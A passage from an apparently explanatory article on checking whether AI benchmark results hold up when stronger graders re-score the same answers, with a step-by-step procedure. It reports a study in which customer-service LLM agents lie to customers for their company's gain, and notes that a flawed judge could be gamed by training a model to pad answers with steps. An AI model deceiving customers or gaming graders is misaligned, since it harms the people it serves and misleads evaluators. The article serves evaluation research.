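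All the memory systems passed their notes to GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote the answers. No grader was weaker than the model whose answers it graded, except when grading some reference answers written by GPT-5. The study shows how much changing the grader can affect scores even in these easier conditions, but not what would happen if the candidate were much stronger than all three graders.

### Results that depend on the grader only in part

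Some evaluations combine a grader's judgments with facts that software records, and only the judgments need re-grading. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether customer-service agents lie when their company would profit from it. Before each conversation, the researchers check that the agent knows what the customer is owed, so that a later false statement is unlikely to be an honest mistake. Afterward, GPT-5.1 judges whether the agent made a false claim and whether the customer noticed. Software records whether the company withheld what it owed, so that result doesn't depend on the grader.

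One of the study's measures is the share of lies that succeed. For most kinds of case, it counts a lie as successful if the customer didn't notice it and the company kept the money or service. A different grader can change both the number of lies found and the number counted as successful. Suppose a grader finds 20 lies in 60 conversations, 12 of which succeeded. A stronger grader then finds 10 subtler lies as well, 9 of which succeeded. The rate of lying rises from 33% to 50%, and the success rate from 60% to 70%. The success rate could plausibly rise like this because a lie subtle enough to fool the first grader may well have fooled the customer too. But if the stronger grader also cleared some statements the first had wrongly called lies, both rates could move either way. The evaluator should therefore report the counts at each step as well as the percentages.

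The researchers count a lie only if GPT-5.1 supplies a quotation that matches something the agent wrote. This stops the grader from inventing statements, but it can still miss a lie or mistake a true statement for a false one. Some of the 18 agents, such as GPT-5.5, are also newer than GPT-5.1.

A weak grader can also distort a finding about people. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how much of human taste can be put into words. On 42 tasks, such as predicting which academic papers win prizes, they had model judges score texts against written criteria and used the scores to predict people's choices. They compared these predictions with those of a model trained directly on the texts and choices. The written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but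 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

If the judges had applied the criteria badly, the criteria would have predicted less, and the judges' weakness would have looked like a limit of language. Spangher and colleagues checked for this by testing judges of different sizes and from different families. Anyone who re-grades such a study should record which criteria mattered, as well as their total predictive power. One grader might recognize clear writing but not originality, another might do the reverse, and both could predict the prizes equally well. The total would then stay the same even though the explanation of what people value had changed.

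### Older models judging newer ones

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports a test with graders that were older, and mostly weaker, than the models they judged. The researchers grouped models by the half-year in which they were released. For each period, they took questions that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly, and kept only the newer models' correct answers. One of those three older models then judged the answers. The aim was to predict how well each newer model would do on harder questions, which the judge never saw.

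The researchers tried two ways of judging. In absolute scoring, the judge read one answer and rated the capability of the model behind it from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it read two answers and chose the one it thought came from the more capable model. The table shows the average squared error of the predictions for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline predicts that every new model is as capable as the average older one.

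| Subject | Baseline | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| **All four** | **1.37** | **1.01** | **0.26** |

An average squared error of 0.26 means a typical prediction was off by about half a unit. On the same scale, GPT-4o and GLM-5.2, an open model from 2026, are 1.8 units apart in science. Pairwise judging had the lowest error in every subject, though its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

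Pairwise judging did well partly because the researchers calibrated it on models of known capability. They assumed that a judge prefers the better of two models more often when the difference between them is larger:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{prefers A})}{P(\text{prefers B})} = k\,(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

Here θ is a model's capability, and k is the judge's sensitivity. Suppose two older models are 0.5 units apart and the judge prefers the better one 73% of the time. The left-hand side is then about 1, so k is about 2. If the judge prefers a new model to the better of those two 88% of the time, the left-hand side is about 2, so the new model is about one unit ahead. A less sensitive judge might prefer the better model only 62% of the time in the first comparison and 73% in the second. Its k would be about 1, so it would also put the new model about one unit ahead. Calibrating k corrects for a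 weak judge making gaps look smaller, as long as the judge is as sensitive to differences among new models as among old ones.

That condition failed in early 2025, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared in the data. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the five reasoning models' mathematical capability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for the three ordinary models released in the same period. Removing the reasoning from the answers reduced the error only to 3.37, so the length and style of the reasoning were probably not the whole cause. An evaluator who checked the judges on every earlier model would have found no sign of this problem.

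When the researchers switched to a different judge among the three strongest older models, a task's average squared error changed by a median of 0.30. They point out that this is much less than the typical difference between pairwise judging and absolute scoring, which was 0.78, so the choice of judge doesn't threaten the comparison of methods. But it is slightly more than the average error of pairwise judging itself, so changing the judge could noticeably change the estimate for one model. The check covered only the strongest judges available in each period, so it doesn't show how quickly the predictions get worse as the judge gets weaker.

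Having the judge read more answers did not always make the predictions more accurate. For mathematics in early 2026, they became less accurate, which suggests that the judge was repeating a systematic mistake. Combining several judges was little better than using one well-chosen judge.

An example from the paper shows what such a mistake could look like. Two models correctly answered a physics question, and Kimi K2 Thinking judged their answers. Under absolute scoring, where it read each answer separately, it gave both 6 out of 10. When it compared them, it preferred the answer from GLM-5.2, the more capable model, because that answer included a rigorous derivation. But the derivation gave the sum of the squares of 1 and −1 as 1 instead of 2, and the judge missed this error in all four of its verdicts. The judge chose the better model because its answer had a derivation, whether or not the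 derivation was right. A developer could exploit such a judge by training a weak model to write more steps.

### A procedure for the test

The following steps combine the useful parts of these studies.

1. **Store everything the grader needs.** This includes the answers, the questions, and any reference solutions or rubrics.
2. **Write down the claim to be tested.** It might be that model A scores above 75%, that it leads model B by ten points, or only that it is better than B.
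3. **Measure the graders.** Have experts label a random sample of answers from each candidate, including the strongest, and calculate every grader's true-positive and false-positive rates for each candidate separately. Drop any grader that isn't clearly stronger than the one below it. At least three should remain.
4. **Change only the grader.** Use the same instructions and the same software for extracting verdicts, show pairs of answers in both orders, and count the verdicts that the software can't read. In a debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, the program recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for option A and kept no count of how often this happened. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points during the debates, and nobody can now tell how much of that came from the arguments.
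5. **Grade every answer with every grader.** Report the scores, gaps and order at each step. Calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a random set of questions from the test and recalculating all the graders' results on that set, so that an unusually easy set affects them all together.
6. **Read the verdicts that changed.** Experts should check a sample of the answers on which the two strongest graders disagree, and a smaller sample of those on which they agree.

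What counts as passing depends on the claim. The table suggests a standard for each kind.

| Claim | The claim passes if |
|---|---|
| A scores above a threshold | The two strongest graders both put A above it by more than the uncertainty, and A's score isn't falling towards it |
| A leads B by a certain amount | The lead divided by the grader's strength stays about the same at every step |
| A is better than B | A leads at every step by more than the uncertainty, and its lead doesn't shrink as the graders improve |

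In the invented example, A's lead over B passes the last two standards if the test has enough questions. The ranking of C and B does not pass, and should be reported as depending on the grader. A weak grader near the bottom of the series may be unable to tell two models apart. A tie at that step is no reason to reject the claim if the stronger graders agree, but a clear reversal needs an explanation.

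The first standard has to be reversed for a safety threshold that a developer hopes a model stays below. Suppose a model scores 40%, 52% and 61% on a dangerous skill as the graders get stronger, and the threshold is 70%. Every score is below the threshold, but the trend gives no reason to think that a fourth, stronger grader would also give a score below 70%.

### The end of the series

Re-grading can go only as far as the strongest grader available, which in a weak-to-strong evaluation is still weaker than the model being graded. Suppose four graders of increasing strength give a model 60%, 70%, 74% and 74%. The true score may be 74%, but it could be 90% if the two strongest graders share a blind spot. This is a particular worry when the strongest graders are all language models, because Goel and colleagues found that language models make similar mistakes.

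Measuring the graders on labelled answers doesn't remove this problem, because experts can usually label only the answers they understand. The evaluator can reduce the risk by ending the series with a different kind of grader, such as a panel of mathematicians or a formal proof checker, which may catch errors that every language model misses. Even if this grader can check only a tenth of the answers, its agreement with the strongest model grader on that tenth makes the convergence more believable, at least for answers of the kind it could check.

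As another safeguard, evaluators can try the test on an older model that today's graders have surpassed. They grade a 2024 model's answers with the graders available at the time, then check whether the result that seemed settled then matches the result from today's best graders. Repeating this for several years shows how often convergence has been misleading. The check would find cases like the failure with reasoning models in early 2025. That failure is also a reason for caution, because a test that worked on past models may not work on a new one that differs from them.

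A failed re-grading test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If two graders rank the models in opposite orders on the same answers, by more than chance would explain, at least one grader is wrong about which model did better, however capable the candidate is. Agreement among all the graders shows only that none of them has contradicted the result so far. Keeping the answers lets someone check it with another grader later.
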